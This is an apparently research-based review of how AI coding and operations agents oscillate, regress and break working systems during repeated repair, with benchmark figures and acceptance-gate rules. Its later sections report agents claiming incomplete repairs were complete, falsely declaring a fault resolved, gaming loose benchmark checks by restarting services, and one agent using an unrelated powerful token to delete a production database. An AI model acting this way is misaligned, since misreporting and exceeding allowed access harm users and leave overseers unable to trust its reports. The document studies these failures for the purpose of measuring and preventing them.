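*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a small compiler function that, when applied repeatedly, never reached a final result for some sums. It put sums into a standard form by moving a multiplication to the right. Such a rule turns `a*b + c` into `c + a*b`, and applying it again changes nothing. But `a*b + c*d` always has a multiplication on the left, so each application swaps the two terms again. The repair left sums of two multiplications unchanged.

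A version that *f* leaves unchanged, such as `c + a*b`, is a fixed point. A cycle is two or more versions that *f* runs through repeatedly, and its length is the number of versions in it. Versions that come before a fixed point or cycle are transient. The fever alarm could enter a cycle of length two if an agent switched the reading to Celsius to correct the display, then back to Fahrenheit to make the alarm sound.

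Suppose *f* depends only on the code, always gives the same output for the same input, and cannot make the program longer without limit. Then every run must end in a fixed point or a cycle, because the number of possible programs is finite. If a run returns to an earlier version after passing through a different one, it will oscillate forever. This doesn't follow for most coding agents, because they remember the conversation and choose their words partly at random, so they may do something different the second time they reach the same version.

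Oscillation is easy to confuse with other ways of taking a long time:

| Pattern | Successive versions | What is going on |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | A, B, A, B | the same changes go in and come out |
| Slow progress | A, B, C, D | every version is new, and faults gradually disappear |
| Repeated failed attempts | A, A, A or A, A′, A″ | edits do not apply, or change only trivial details |
| Fixed point | A, B, B, B | further rounds change nothing |

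Researchers also use words like "loop" for repeated actions. In *DeLoop* (2026), an agent is looping if it repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result. One agent counting servers on a grid ran the same search three times because it never marked the server it had found. By this definition, an agent that reruns a test after an edit and gets the same error is also looping, even if it has never tried that version of the code before.

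*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) manually classified 150 failed attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. Some agents kept producing nearly identical patches, perhaps with a variable renamed. Others abandoned each failed approach for an unrelated one. Both patterns waste time, but neither requires the code to return to an earlier state.

### Repair without tests or memory

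*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) studied a loop simple enough to show true cycles. It used 20 programming-contest problems and, for each, 40 C++ programs that people had submitted, some correct and some not. The programs were typically about 40 lines long. In each round, a model received the current program and could change it. The prompt said only that the program might or might not contain bugs. The model had no tests, no record of earlier rounds and no description of the problem the program was meant to solve. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's hidden tests, about 23 on average.

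The study compared two ways of editing. With whole-file edits, the model wrote out the entire corrected program. With single edits, it named the most important bug, if any, and gave one search-and-replace instruction, which a script then applied. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both small and much less capable than current ones.

The repair rate is the chance that a round makes an incorrect program correct, and the damage rate is the chance that it makes a correct program incorrect. The table gives both rates for runs in which the model always chose its most likely next word, so *f* always gives the same output for the same input. The last column comes from a formula explained below.

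| Starting program | Model | Edits | Repair rate | Damage rate | Estimated long-run share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Gemini | single | 0.062 | 0.293 | 17.5% |
| Correct | Gemini | whole-file | 0.040 | 0.165 | 19.5% |
| Correct | Qwen | single | 0.041 | 0.424 | 8.8% |
| Correct | Qwen | whole-file | 0.016 | 0.099 | 13.9% |
| Incorrect | Gemini | single | 0.023 | 0.261 | 8.1% |
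| Incorrect | Gemini | whole-file | 0.101 | 0.073 | 58.0% |
| Incorrect | Qwen | single | 0.004 | 0.440 | 0.9% |
| Incorrect | Qwen | whole-file | 0.019 | 0.063 | 23.2% |

Runs that start from a correct program can also have a repair rate, because the model may break the program and later repair it. With single edits, Gemini broke a correct program in 29% of rounds and repaired an incorrect one in 6%. Wang-Lin and colleagues conclude that the damage rate is at least as high as the repair rate, but in their results Gemini repaired programs more often than it broke them when it rewrote whole files that had been incorrect at the start.

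The researchers repeated the experiment with some randomness in the choice of words. For Gemini's single edits to initially correct programs, the repair rate was 0.020 and the damage rate 0.216. With whole-file edits, the rates were 0.003 and 0.015. The runs with randomness lasted up to 100 rounds, whereas the others stopped as soon as a version recurred. Many rounds in which nothing changed probably pulled the averages down, so the lower rates do not show that randomness makes repair safer.

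#### Why single edits cycle more

Single edits led to more and longer cycles than whole-file edits did, and runs with single edits took more rounds to settle. To check whether the written reasoning caused this difference, Wang-Lin and colleagues had Gemini write the same kind of reasoning before a whole-file edit, and the difference remained. But single edits also limited the model to one bug per round, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the format from that of the limit.

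The researchers suggest that a model often has one preferred way of writing a program. It can produce that version directly when rewriting the whole file, but if it has to make one edit at a time, it may pass through versions that mix two designs and don't work. Coupled faults cause the same difficulty, but here the program may have been correct to begin with.

In one two-step cycle, Gemini replaced `l - k + 1` with `l - k` in a line that calculated the length of a piece of text from two positions, *k* and *l*, then changed it back in the next round. Its stated reasoning contradicted the edit both times. It wrote that the length should be `l - k + 1` before removing that expression, and explained why the expression was wrong before restoring it.

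Some cycles contained only correct versions of the program, which wastes effort but does not harm users. Others contained only incorrect versions, and some contained both. If a limit on the number of rounds ends a mixed cycle, the agent hands over a working program only if the last round happened to produce one.

A fixed point doesn't necessarily mean that the model found no bugs. In a run of single edits, the code could also stop changing because the model replaced a line with an identical one or searched for text that was not in the program. Sometimes the model's output broke down into endlessly repeated comments.

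#### An internal signal for "buggy code"

Wang-Lin and colleagues also looked inside Qwen to find out why it edits so readily. They asked it whether each program contained a bug and kept the programs for which its confidence in either answer was at least 90%. A neural network represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. The researchers averaged the activations for the programs Qwen classified as buggy and for those it classified as clean, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the space of activations.

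From about the 19th layer on, a program's position along this direction separated the two groups almost perfectly. In those layers, the direction had little in common with the one that makes Qwen print "Y" rather than "N", so it seems to represent more than the answer Qwen is about to give.

Pushing Qwen's activations along the direction towards "clean" during repair stopped the edits altogether, so Qwen broke no correct programs and repaired no incorrect ones. A push towards "buggy" produced slightly more rounds of editing, but many runs then ended early because Qwen tried to replace text that did not exist. In a separate demonstration, a strong push towards "buggy" made Qwen report a fault in a program that correctly prints "Hello, World!", and a push towards "clean" made it accept "Hello, Word!" as correct.

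The direction therefore controls how readily the model edits, but it does not make the model better at telling correct code from incorrect. The researchers built it from Qwen's judgments, not from test results. Turning it down lowers the damage rate but also reduces repairs.

### What share of programs ends up correct?

The repair and damage rates can be combined to estimate where a long series of repairs leads. Let *q* be the share of programs that are correct now, α the repair rate and β the damage rate. After one more round, the correct programs are those that were correct and escaped damage, plus those that were incorrect and got repaired:

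$$q_{n+1} = (1-\beta)\,q_n + \alpha\,(1-q_n)$$

The share stops changing when the number of programs damaged in each round equals the number repaired, so that βq = α(1 − q). Solving for *q* gives the long-run share:

$$q^* = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

For Gemini's single edits to initially correct programs, this is 0.062 / (0.062 + 0.293), or about 0.175. The distance from the long-run share shrinks by the same factor each round:

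$$q_n = q^* + (q_0 - q^*)(1-\alpha-\beta)^n$$

Here the factor is 0.645. If every program is correct at the start, about 71% are correct after one round, 52% after two, 27% after five and 18% after ten. With whole-file edits, the long-run share of correct programs is slightly higher, at 19.5%, but the factor is 0.795, so the share falls much more slowly and is about 45% after five rounds.

The long-run share is also a break-even point. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) uses the same equation to show that another round does more harm than good, on average, whenever the current share is above that point. A model with a damage rate of 1% and a repair rate of 9% breaks even at 90%. If 95% of its programs are already correct, it should stop, even though its repair rate is nine times its damage rate.

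Test results don't remove this risk. Gao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct revise faulty Python functions three times, even once a function was correct. When the model saw up-to-date results from some of the tests, 82.0% of the functions were correct after the first revision but only 67.3% after the second. Only 84.7% were correct at any point, so these figures imply that the second revision broke roughly a fifth of the functions that were correct after the first.

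The formula is a two-state approximation because it treats all correct programs as alike and all incorrect programs as alike. If they were, the starting point would have no effect on the long-run share. But with Wang-Lin and colleagues' results for Gemini's whole-file edits, the formula gives a share of 19.5% if the programs started out correct and 58.0% if they started out incorrect. Repairing a program that a person got wrong is evidently a different kind of task from repairing one that the model has just broken.

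Another problem is that a run can reach a fixed point, a version the model leaves unchanged. From then on, the program's damage rate is zero if that version is correct, and its repair rate is zero if it is incorrect. The actual long-run share of correct programs therefore depends on how many runs get stuck on a correct version and how much time the others spend on correct versions as they cycle. The 17.5% is a projection that assumes the average damage and repair rates stay constant from round to round, not a count of programs that were correct at the end.

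### When one repair reopens another

The two-state model does not explain why repairs do damage. Engineers designing physical products such as cars developed a different model for problems that create work for one another. Moving one part may mean redesigning its neighbour, and the redesigned neighbour may then no longer fit the first part.

In *Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration* (Smith and Eppinger, 1997), a table of numbers called a work transformation matrix represents these effects. It gives the share of each task's work that remains after a round and the amount of rework that each task creates for the others. For two coupled faults, suppose that each round closes all the open work on both. But each unit of repair to A reopens *b* units of work on B, and each unit of repair to B reopens *a* units of work on A:

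$$\begin{pmatrix}A_{n+1}\\B_{n+1}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&a\\b&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}A_n\\B_n\end{pmatrix}$$

The long-term behaviour depends on the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it multiplies certain combinations of A and B without changing their proportions. They are the solutions of λ² = *ab*:

$$\lambda = \pm\sqrt{ab}$$

The size of the eigenvalues determines whether the open work shrinks or grows, and the negative eigenvalue can make it alternate between the faults. The table shows three examples, each starting with one unit of open work on A and none on B.

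| Round | *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.8 | *a* = 0.5, *b* = 2 | *a* = 1, *b* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 on A | 1 on A | 1 on A |
| 1 | 0.8 on B | 2 on B | 1.2 on B |
| 2 | 0.4 on A | 1 on A | 1.2 on A |
| 3 | 0.32 on B | 2 on B | 1.44 on B |
| 4 | 0.16 on A | 1 on A | 1.44 on A |

With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.8, *ab* is 0.4 and the eigenvalues are about ±0.63. Every two rounds, the open work falls to 40% of what it was. The total amount of repair is

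$$1 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.32 + \dots = \frac{1+0.8}{1-0.4} = 3$$

An agent that began with one unit of work has to do three. It makes steady progress, but someone who watched only A would see the problem go away, come back and go away again.

When *ab* = 1, as in the middle column, the work never ends. In the simplest case, *a* = *b* = 1, every repair reopens as much work as it closes. When *ab* is above 1, the open work grows over every two rounds, by 20% in the last column. The open work can still shrink toward zero if only one weight is above 1. With *b* = 2 and *a* = 0.25, it doubles every other round but halves over every two rounds, going from 1 to 2, then to 0.5, 1 and 0.25.

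*Information hiding in product development* (Yassine, Joglekar and colleagues, 2003) uses the term design churn for any project in which the number of open problems does not fall steadily. By this definition, the example with weights of 2 and 0.25 churns even though it will finish. Churn differs from oscillation because a project can churn without ever returning to an earlier design, and an agent can oscillate between two versions with the same number of failing tests.

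According to DSMweb's *Advanced Numerical DSM techniques*, the tasks that people will have to redo many times in a project with many tasks are those with the greatest weight in the combinations that belong to the largest eigenvalues. The same calculation could identify which software faults an agent should repair together. But it would need values for the weights, which might change from one patch to the next. It also assumes that rework is proportional to the amount of repair, even though a single changed character can break an entire program.

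#### Acting on old information

Delays can make churn worse. Yassine and colleagues studied car projects in which small teams design parts and a central team checks that the parts fit together. The small teams report progress continually, but the central team replies only at intervals. Between replies, the small teams keep working from information that may be out of date. According to one manager at a car manufacturer, "we just churn and chase our tails" until someone admits that they will miss the launch date.

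A coding agent has the same problem if it receives test results for an earlier version of the code. Gao and colleagues found a run of an exercise in encrypting text by shifting its letters, in which a model corrected the shift from 12 to 4. The loop then gave the model the old version's error report as if it described the new one, and the model changed the shift back to 12.

In one experiment, researchers gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct correct solutions to 27 exercises, five times each, and allowed it to return them unchanged. It broke 4 of the 135 solutions when given current test results and 34 when given an error report from an incorrect version. Because the starting programs were identical, this is strong evidence that outdated error reports cause damage.

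A single outdated test report reverses one repair, but a constant delay in reports could keep an agent cycling between versions. Suppose an agent starts with an incorrect version, can switch only between it and a correct one, and switches only when a test fails. If each result describes the current version, the agent switches once and keeps the correct version. If every result after the first describes the version from the previous round, the agent settles into a three-round cycle and has the correct version in only one of those rounds.

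### Agents with tests and memory

Agents that can run tests and remember earlier attempts should oscillate less than the models in a blind loop, though there is little evidence on how often they oscillate. Studies of these agents count reverted edits, repeated actions or pieces of code that reappear, but not how often the whole program returns to an earlier version and then goes through the same changes again.

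Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, come closest for ordinary bug fixing. They analysed 4,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by SWE-agent and OpenHands, each with four models. Agents reverted a successful edit more often in attempts that failed than in attempts that solved the task. But reverting an edit can be sensible. In the researchers' example, an agent changed a file from version A to version B, saw tests fail and restored A. This would be a cycle only if the agent then went back to B.

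In one of the stuck attempts, an agent tried 183 times to replace text in the same file, without success, until it used up its budget. Because the file never changed, this was repeated failure rather than oscillation, although Liu and colleagues use "oscillatory" for repeated actions in general.

They also tested whether an outside program could break such loops. They selected 86 cases in which SWE-agent, with one of three models, kept getting stuck when they reran it. During each new attempt, a monitor checked for a repeating series of actions. If it detected one, it discarded the latest step and told the agent to summarize the failure and choose one decisive next step. The repetition disappeared in all but about five cases, and the number of tasks solved rose from 9 to about 19. The monitor also intervened when an agent skipped testing or spent too long searching, so breaking loops may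 account for only part of the improvement.

*Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri et al., 2026) measured how often agents undo their own work when they remember the whole session. A simulated user asked Codex and Claude Code ten times in a row to refactor a program (improve its structure without changing what it does). The user never said what to improve. The programs were 50 short, clean solutions to standard exercises and ten larger pieces of student coursework.

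The table gives averages per program for the short exercises. An element is a named unit of code, such as a function.

| Model | Elements added and later removed | Elements deleted and later restored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.78 | 1.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.72 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 0.02 |

GPT-5.4 removed the most of its own additions, 13 per program, and GPT-5.5 removed the fewest, 1.5. These counts probably overstate wasted work, because a function that the agent adds and later renames also counts as removed. Restored elements are better evidence of going back and forth, and they were very rare for the Claude models. However, a restored function may have the same name but different contents. No one had reported a fault in these programs, so the results show how agents respond to pressure to keep editing, not how they repair coupled faults.

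The study also illustrates that an agent with memory can start editing again after a round without changes, so such a round is not a fixed point. On the short exercises, Claude Opus 4.8 first left the code alone after about three requests on average. When the requests continued, it resumed editing and changed almost seven times as many lines as the original program contained. In a small test on one program, GPT-5.5 removed and restored more of its own work when given more time to reason.

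The largest count of reversals comes from a study of configuration files for cloud services. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large revise these files for up to five rounds, using error messages from automatic checkers. They report that in 28.5% of 5,968 runs, at least one security check passed, failed and passed again, or the reverse.

The 28.5% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that only 13.8% of runs had regressions. The paper defines a regression as a check going from passing to failing, and every reversal counted in the 28.5% includes one. The two counts must therefore follow different rules. The regression count compares only consecutive rounds that both have check results, so it can miss a check that passed before a round with an invalid file and failed after it. The 28.5% is therefore not a reliable rate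 of oscillation. In any case, a check can return to an earlier result without the file returning to an earlier version.

A more reliable figure is that 36.6% of the regressions disappeared later in the same run, four fifths of those in the next round. In these cases a check passed, failed and passed again, as one would expect from a loop that corrects its mistakes. This would be oscillation only if the check kept failing again. The checks that reversed most often concerned access permissions, and Agyekum and Santos suggest that the models switch between versions that each satisfy only some of the rules.

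Researchers could measure true cycles from the records that agents already produce. They would hash the code after every edit, look for hashes that recur, and check whether the same edits follow. They would need to ignore spacing and comments when hashing, or a cycle in which the agent rewords a comment each time would look like a series of new versions.

Repair loops can also stabilize when faults mask one another. In the compiler project, random test programs exposed seven faults in the first round, and an eighth emerged while the agent was repairing them. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* reports that the last eight of the 16 rounds, each lasting half an hour, found no new failures.

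## Regressions in multi-step tasks outside programming

Unlike a program's code, the condition of a website or chat service can change between an agent's edits, because the service keeps receiving requests during the repair and relies on other systems. Site reliability engineering is the work of keeping such services running.

### Faults coupled through load

A large service usually consists of many small programs that send one another requests. If an answer doesn't arrive in time, the caller often sends the request again. Retrying helps when the request got lost, but it adds work when the receiver is just slow.

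*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle 10 requests per second on average and normally receives 9.5. Callers wait nine seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. Once about 90 requests are waiting, a new one takes nine seconds to reach the front, so callers start to time out and retry. Traffic rose to 20 requests per second for 200 seconds and then returned to normal, but the queue had not emptied 600 seconds later. Without retries, a queue of 100 would clear in about 200 seconds. Cutting new requests to 8 per second let the server recover quickly.

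A failure that outlasts its trigger like this is called metastable. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to components that each behave sensibly alone but destabilize one another. The caller resends because it has had no answer, and the server then wastes capacity on requests it has already answered. One remedy is for the server to handle original requests before retries. The paper also analyses an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept swinging up and down. This oscillation was in the running system and could occur without anyone repeating a repair.

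### A restart that breaks a working service

Suppose an online shop has a catalogue service and a payment service, which share a database that can answer 40 requests per second. The catalogue service receives 100 requests per second, but it keeps recent answers in memory, so it passes only 10 on to the database. The catalogue service then hangs, and an agent restarts it. The table shows how many requests reach the database each second.

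| Situation | From the catalogue | From payments | Total (capacity 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Catalogue service hangs | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Just after the restart | 100 | 5 | 105 |
| Once every request is retried once | 200 | 10 | 210 |
| Restart with a limit on the catalogue | 30 | 5 | 35 |

The restart empties the catalogue service's cache, so every request goes to the database. The queue grows by 65 requests per second. After just over a second, 80 requests are waiting and a new one waits two seconds for an answer. If both services time out after two seconds and retry once, the load doubles. The catalogue service discards late answers, so its cache stays almost empty and the overload continues.

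Payments worked while the catalogue was down, but repairing the catalogue broke them. An agent that checks only whether the catalogue service is running will conclude that the repair succeeded. If the agent restarts the service again, it also erases the few answers already stored in memory.

The hung service masked another fault, the lack of a limit on how many requests the catalogue can send to the database. With a limit of 30 requests per second, the database can keep up while the memory refills. Some customers see an error page in the meantime, but payments keep working. As with the division by zero in the sales report, the safe order is to repair the masked fault first, although it isn't causing any failures yet.

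### Agents that repair live systems

Researchers test agents on such problems by running an application on a small cluster of machines, introducing faults and letting the agent issue commands. Early benchmarks used loose checks. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIOpsLab accepts a repair if every service is up afterwards, and that ITBench accepts it if the alert clears. The restart in the example could pass both checks.

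*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a program that just keeps restarting services can "solve" 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without removing the fault. ITBench's successor, ITBench-AA, tests only diagnosis, using 59 incidents. An agent scores zero on an incident if it misses any root cause. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the best score on it is 46.7%, by Claude Opus 4.7.

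SREGym has 90 problems and checks both whether the fault is gone and whether the system is healthy. Clark and colleagues tested three agents on it, using models from early 2026. On problems taken from the older benchmarks, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired the failure in 60.8% of runs. On 13 problems of new kinds, including hardware faults and metastable failures, it did so in 28.2% of runs. The second figure is rough, because Claude Code succeeded in 48.7% of runs on the same 13 problems when the researchers added unrelated disturbances, which should have made the problems harder.

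The metastable problems pair a visible fault, such as a service that retries too aggressively, with a hidden one, such as a cap on the service's computing power. Correcting only the visible fault does not end the failure. No agent identified both faults and how they interacted. One run of Codex found the cap but dismissed the other fault as a side effect. Agents sometimes restored the service anyway by correcting the visible fault and restarting the affected programs, which cleared the backlog of retries. A restart can therefore end one overload and start another, depending on what the restarted program had in memory.

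#### Several faults at once

Fu and colleagues tested newer models and checked repairs more strictly. Their benchmark has 20 tasks across three applications, and an agent gets an hour per task. Hidden checks then measure the service under continuing traffic for three minutes. They also restart the affected part or set off the trigger again, and test for lost data and forbidden changes. Ten models made 3,000 attempts in total. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 59% of its attempts.

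Twelve of the tasks contain two or three faults:

| Repairs the agent made | Attempts | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| All of those in the reference solution | 964 | 53% |
| Only some | 595 | 2.5% |
| None | 220 | 0% |

The low pass rate for partial repairs is expected, because the checks cover every fault. Agents declared 549 of the 595 partial repairs (92%) complete, which is more informative. These faults may not all be coupled, since Fu and colleagues do not report what happens to the service after each repair alone. How often coupling causes failures in live repair is therefore unmeasured.

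Some agents made the right repair and then spoiled it. Across all 20 tasks, 1,638 attempts included every action in the reference solution, but 672 of these still failed. About half of the failures occurred because the service had not recovered, for instance while a backlog was still draining. Fu and colleagues describe most of the rest as agents undoing their own success. That description fits 38 cases in which an agent correctly set a database connection limit and then raised it too far. It fits the largest group less well. In those 145 cases, an agent moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe, which seems more like an unfinished repair.

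Agents that made no further changes after the complete repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% of those that did. Agents probably make more changes on harder tasks, so the extra changes may explain only part of the gap.

#### Harm done by the repair

None of these benchmarks reports how often a repair breaks a healthy service, the equivalent of a broken pass-to-pass test. The closest figure comes from database repair. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave automated systems 106 faults in live PostgreSQL databases. The systems achieved the required outcome in 19.6% of 848 runs and did so safely in 12.4%. If the 19.6% includes every safe pass, more than a third of the successful repairs broke a safety rule. Human database administrators repaired 93.4% safely, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

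A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a suitable repair either. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026) lists valid and invalid actions for each incident. For example, restarting a service does not help if it failed because it cannot look up another service's address. Fu and colleagues quote the benchmark's main result, that models chose an invalid action for 39.5% to 62.0% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly. Many of these actions would have no effect, so the percentages don't measure how often the models would cause harm.

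Independent measurements from real companies are missing. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research survey, cites one agent with a 7.1% rate of "agent-induced errors" after more than a year in use. According to the survey, every such report comes from the company that built the agent, and no one has independently replicated the results.

### Checks that go out of date

A live service can pass a check and fail it a second later, whereas a program's tests usually give the same result when rerun on the same code. Fu and colleagues demonstrated this with a modified task in which an outside process restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault after making a test entry in the database that happened to succeed before the fault returned. On the unmodified task, the agent repaired the fault and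 reported it correctly in all 17 runs.

Less artificial systems also recreate faults. *DiagDBench* (2026) describes a GPT-6 Astra agent working on a database slowed by blocked sessions. The agent noticed that the same updates kept arriving, but it spent four rounds clearing sessions and never dealt with the jobs sending those updates. The workload brought the failure back, which looks like oscillation from the outside even though the agent never undid its own repair.

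A check can also fail because it runs too early. A correct repair may seem to have no effect until a backlog drains, and an agent that reacts by changing something else may break the repair. This is less of a problem in code, where waiting longer before running a test rarely changes the result.

### Actions that cannot be undone

An agent can normally restore a program's earlier code exactly. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to offer the same safety when repairing cloud services. The system groups up to 20 commands into one repair and compares the service's severity score before and after. This score is a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. If it is higher after the repair, the system undoes the commands in reverse order.

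Because STRATUS compares severity only at the start and end of a repair, it can accept one that temporarily makes the problem worse. In the paper's illustration, moving work off a faulty machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9. This suits coupled faults, where one repair may do harm until the next is in place, although users are still affected by the temporary increase. The severity score has the same weakness as regression reduction, because a repair that clears three alerts and causes two new ones can still count as an improvement.

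STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many failures as earlier agents on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks with loose checks. It also had the highest repair rate, 78.5%, on SREGym's stricter tests. Clark and colleagues attribute this result to its ability to undo and retry.

The guarantee depends on the undo restoring the earlier state exactly. STRATUS rejects or replaces commands that it can't reverse, for instance by moving a file to a backup location instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is hard when an application keeps its own state or interacts with the outside world. In the shop example, undoing the restart would not bring back what the catalogue held in memory, and nothing can recall an e-mail that a service has already sent.

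The most serious regressions are those that delete data. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes three incidents in which agents deleted production databases. In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS ran into mismatched credentials during a task in a test environment. It found an overly powerful access token in an unrelated file and deleted the storage volume that held the production database and its backups. The hosting provider recovered the data from copies that the agent could not reach.

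Kaya and colleagues then gave small open-weight models tasks with hidden hazards on nine database systems. In one task, a nightly report keeps failing because five orders have negative totals. An agent can make the report work by deleting those orders, and a test that checks only the report would pass.

The database's default settings partly determined how much data the agents permanently destroyed. Across all the tasks, agents permanently lost protected records in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite, but in none of 432 trials on Cassandra, which saves a copy before it empties or removes a table. The 15% figure overstates the loss of original data, because in more than half of the trials with losses, the agent destroyed only a backup copy. In at least a fifth of the trials that caused damage, the agent left no usable account of it, usually because it ran out of turns. Current models may behave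 quite differently.

### Documents that should come back unchanged

Most documents have no test suite, so *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures damage with pairs of edits that cancel out. For example, a model splits an organization's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense, then merges the files back into one in date order. The model makes each edit in a new session. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. Returning to an earlier version is therefore the goal here, although it was a sign of trouble in the repair loop that Wang-Lin and colleagues studied.

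The benchmark covers 52 kinds of document, from recipes and subtitles to Python code. A separate program for each kind compares the content and ignores harmless differences. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg costs nothing, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply. The researchers had 19 models make ten round trips, or 20 edits, on each document:

| Model | Content preserved after 2 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with at least one large loss |
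|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |

The three best models lost 25% of the content on average, or about 1.4% per edit. Most round trips did little harm, but a few lost at least ten percentage points each, and these accounted for about 80% of the total damage. A user who checks the first few edits carefully may therefore find nothing wrong. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while stronger ones more often altered it, which is harder to notice.

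Python was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Laban and colleagues found that models generally did better on code-like documents than on ordinary prose. When four of the models could read and write files and run code, their average final score fell by about six points, and GPT-5.4's fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The researchers used a basic agent program, so a better one might change this result. All the models are older than the current ones.

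A model that ignored both instructions would get a perfect score, so the researchers checked that the models were attempting the edits. The score also misses any mistake that the return edit happens to reverse.

Every document in the study starts out correct, so the study measures how agents damage documents but not how they repair coupled faults. For example, a budget might contain a wrong expense and a wrong total that someone adjusted to hide it. Correcting only the expense would make the budget stop adding up. How often agents get such repairs wrong in documents remains unmeasured.

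## Checks before a patch is accepted

A gate is a rule for accepting or rejecting a patch based on the results of checks. In the eight-turn experiment by Ma and colleagues, a gate prevented most of DeepSeek-V3's losses. But gates differ in what they compare, and one that works well for independent faults can accept a dangerous repair of coupled faults or reject a correct repair.

### Five rules applied to the fever alarm

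Two of the fever alarm's four tests pass while both faults are present, and repairing either fault alone fixes one failing test but breaks a passing one. The table shows how five rules treat four possible patches. In the fourth row, a user has reported the wrong number on the display, so the repair must make T1 pass.

| Rule for accepting a patch | Adds a blank line | Repairs only A | Repairs only B | Repairs both |
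|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least as many tests pass as before | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| More tests pass than before | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| No passing test breaks | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| T1 passes and no passing test breaks | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| At least one failing test now passes | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |

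The first rule approves both single repairs, including the one that leaves the alarm unable to sound. It would also approve undoing that repair. An agent could switch the reading between Celsius and Fahrenheit forever, and the rule would approve every patch.

The second rule, that the number of passing tests must rise with every accepted patch, prevents the program from returning to an earlier accepted version, as long as the tests give consistent results. If two of four tests pass at the start, the gate can accept at most two patches. But it still accepts a patch that breaks some tests if it fixes more, such as one that fixes three and breaks one.

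Under the third rule, no test can go from passing to failing. The program can cycle only between versions that pass exactly the same tests. The rule also accepts patches that do nothing, so designers combine it with a requirement that the repair works. *EviACT* (2026), a repair system, writes the combination as a product:

$$g(p) = I_{\text{target}}(p)\cdot I_{\text{regression}}(p)$$

The first factor is 1 if patch *p* passes the target tests, and the second is 1 if it passes the full regression suite. Each factor is otherwise 0. A patch that repairs only A scores 1 × 0 = 0, so the gate rejects it.

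Rejecting the patch protects patients, but the display stays wrong until the agent also repairs a threshold that nobody has complained about. A strict gate prevents damage from coupled faults, but it also blocks their repair unless the agent fixes both in one patch.

Some acceptance rules prevent masked faults from being repaired in the safe order. In the sales report example, fixing the division by zero first changes no test result, so a rule that requires test results to improve would reject the patch. Only the first and third rules in the table would accept it.

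*TDAD* reports that no patch in its main experiment both resolved its task and broke an existing test, which would mean that strict gates block almost no correct repairs. However, SWE-bench's own software counts a task as resolved only if nothing broke, so if the count came from there, it had to be zero. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), which studies repairs that programs need after a library changes, has a better design because it counts both the wrong repairs that each gate lets through and the correct ones that it blocks. No one has measured how often strict gates block correct repairs of coupled faults.

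#### Drafts and releases

The fifth rule is too loose for a finished patch but useful for a draft. *SiblingRepair* (2026), a tool for bugs that need edits in several places, classes a patch as promising if any failing test now passes or gets past the point where it failed before. The tool keeps promising patches and tries to build on them.

The tool would keep the repair of A because T1 now passes, then look for an edit elsewhere that completes the repair. The second condition helps when one test checks two thresholds in turn. Correcting the first threshold moves the failure to the second, which counts as progress, but if the second is corrected first, the test still fails at the first and the tool detects no change.

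A loose rule for drafts and a strict rule for releases work well for coupled faults, because a bad intermediate version does no harm if nobody runs it.

A rejected draft can also help locate the remaining fault. After the repair of A, the alarm stays silent at 39 °C, which points to the threshold. A gate that restores the old code and reports only "rejected" discards this information. *EviACT* sends the failure evidence back to the agent. If the target tests keep failing, it looks for the fault elsewhere. This happened on about 15% of tasks in a 300-task benchmark, and the agent then solved 24% of those. With coupled faults, a broken regression test should also prompt a wider search.

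None of the five rules distinguishes an alarm that never sounds from one that always sounds. A gate can do so only if someone has specified tests, such as T2, that no patch may break.

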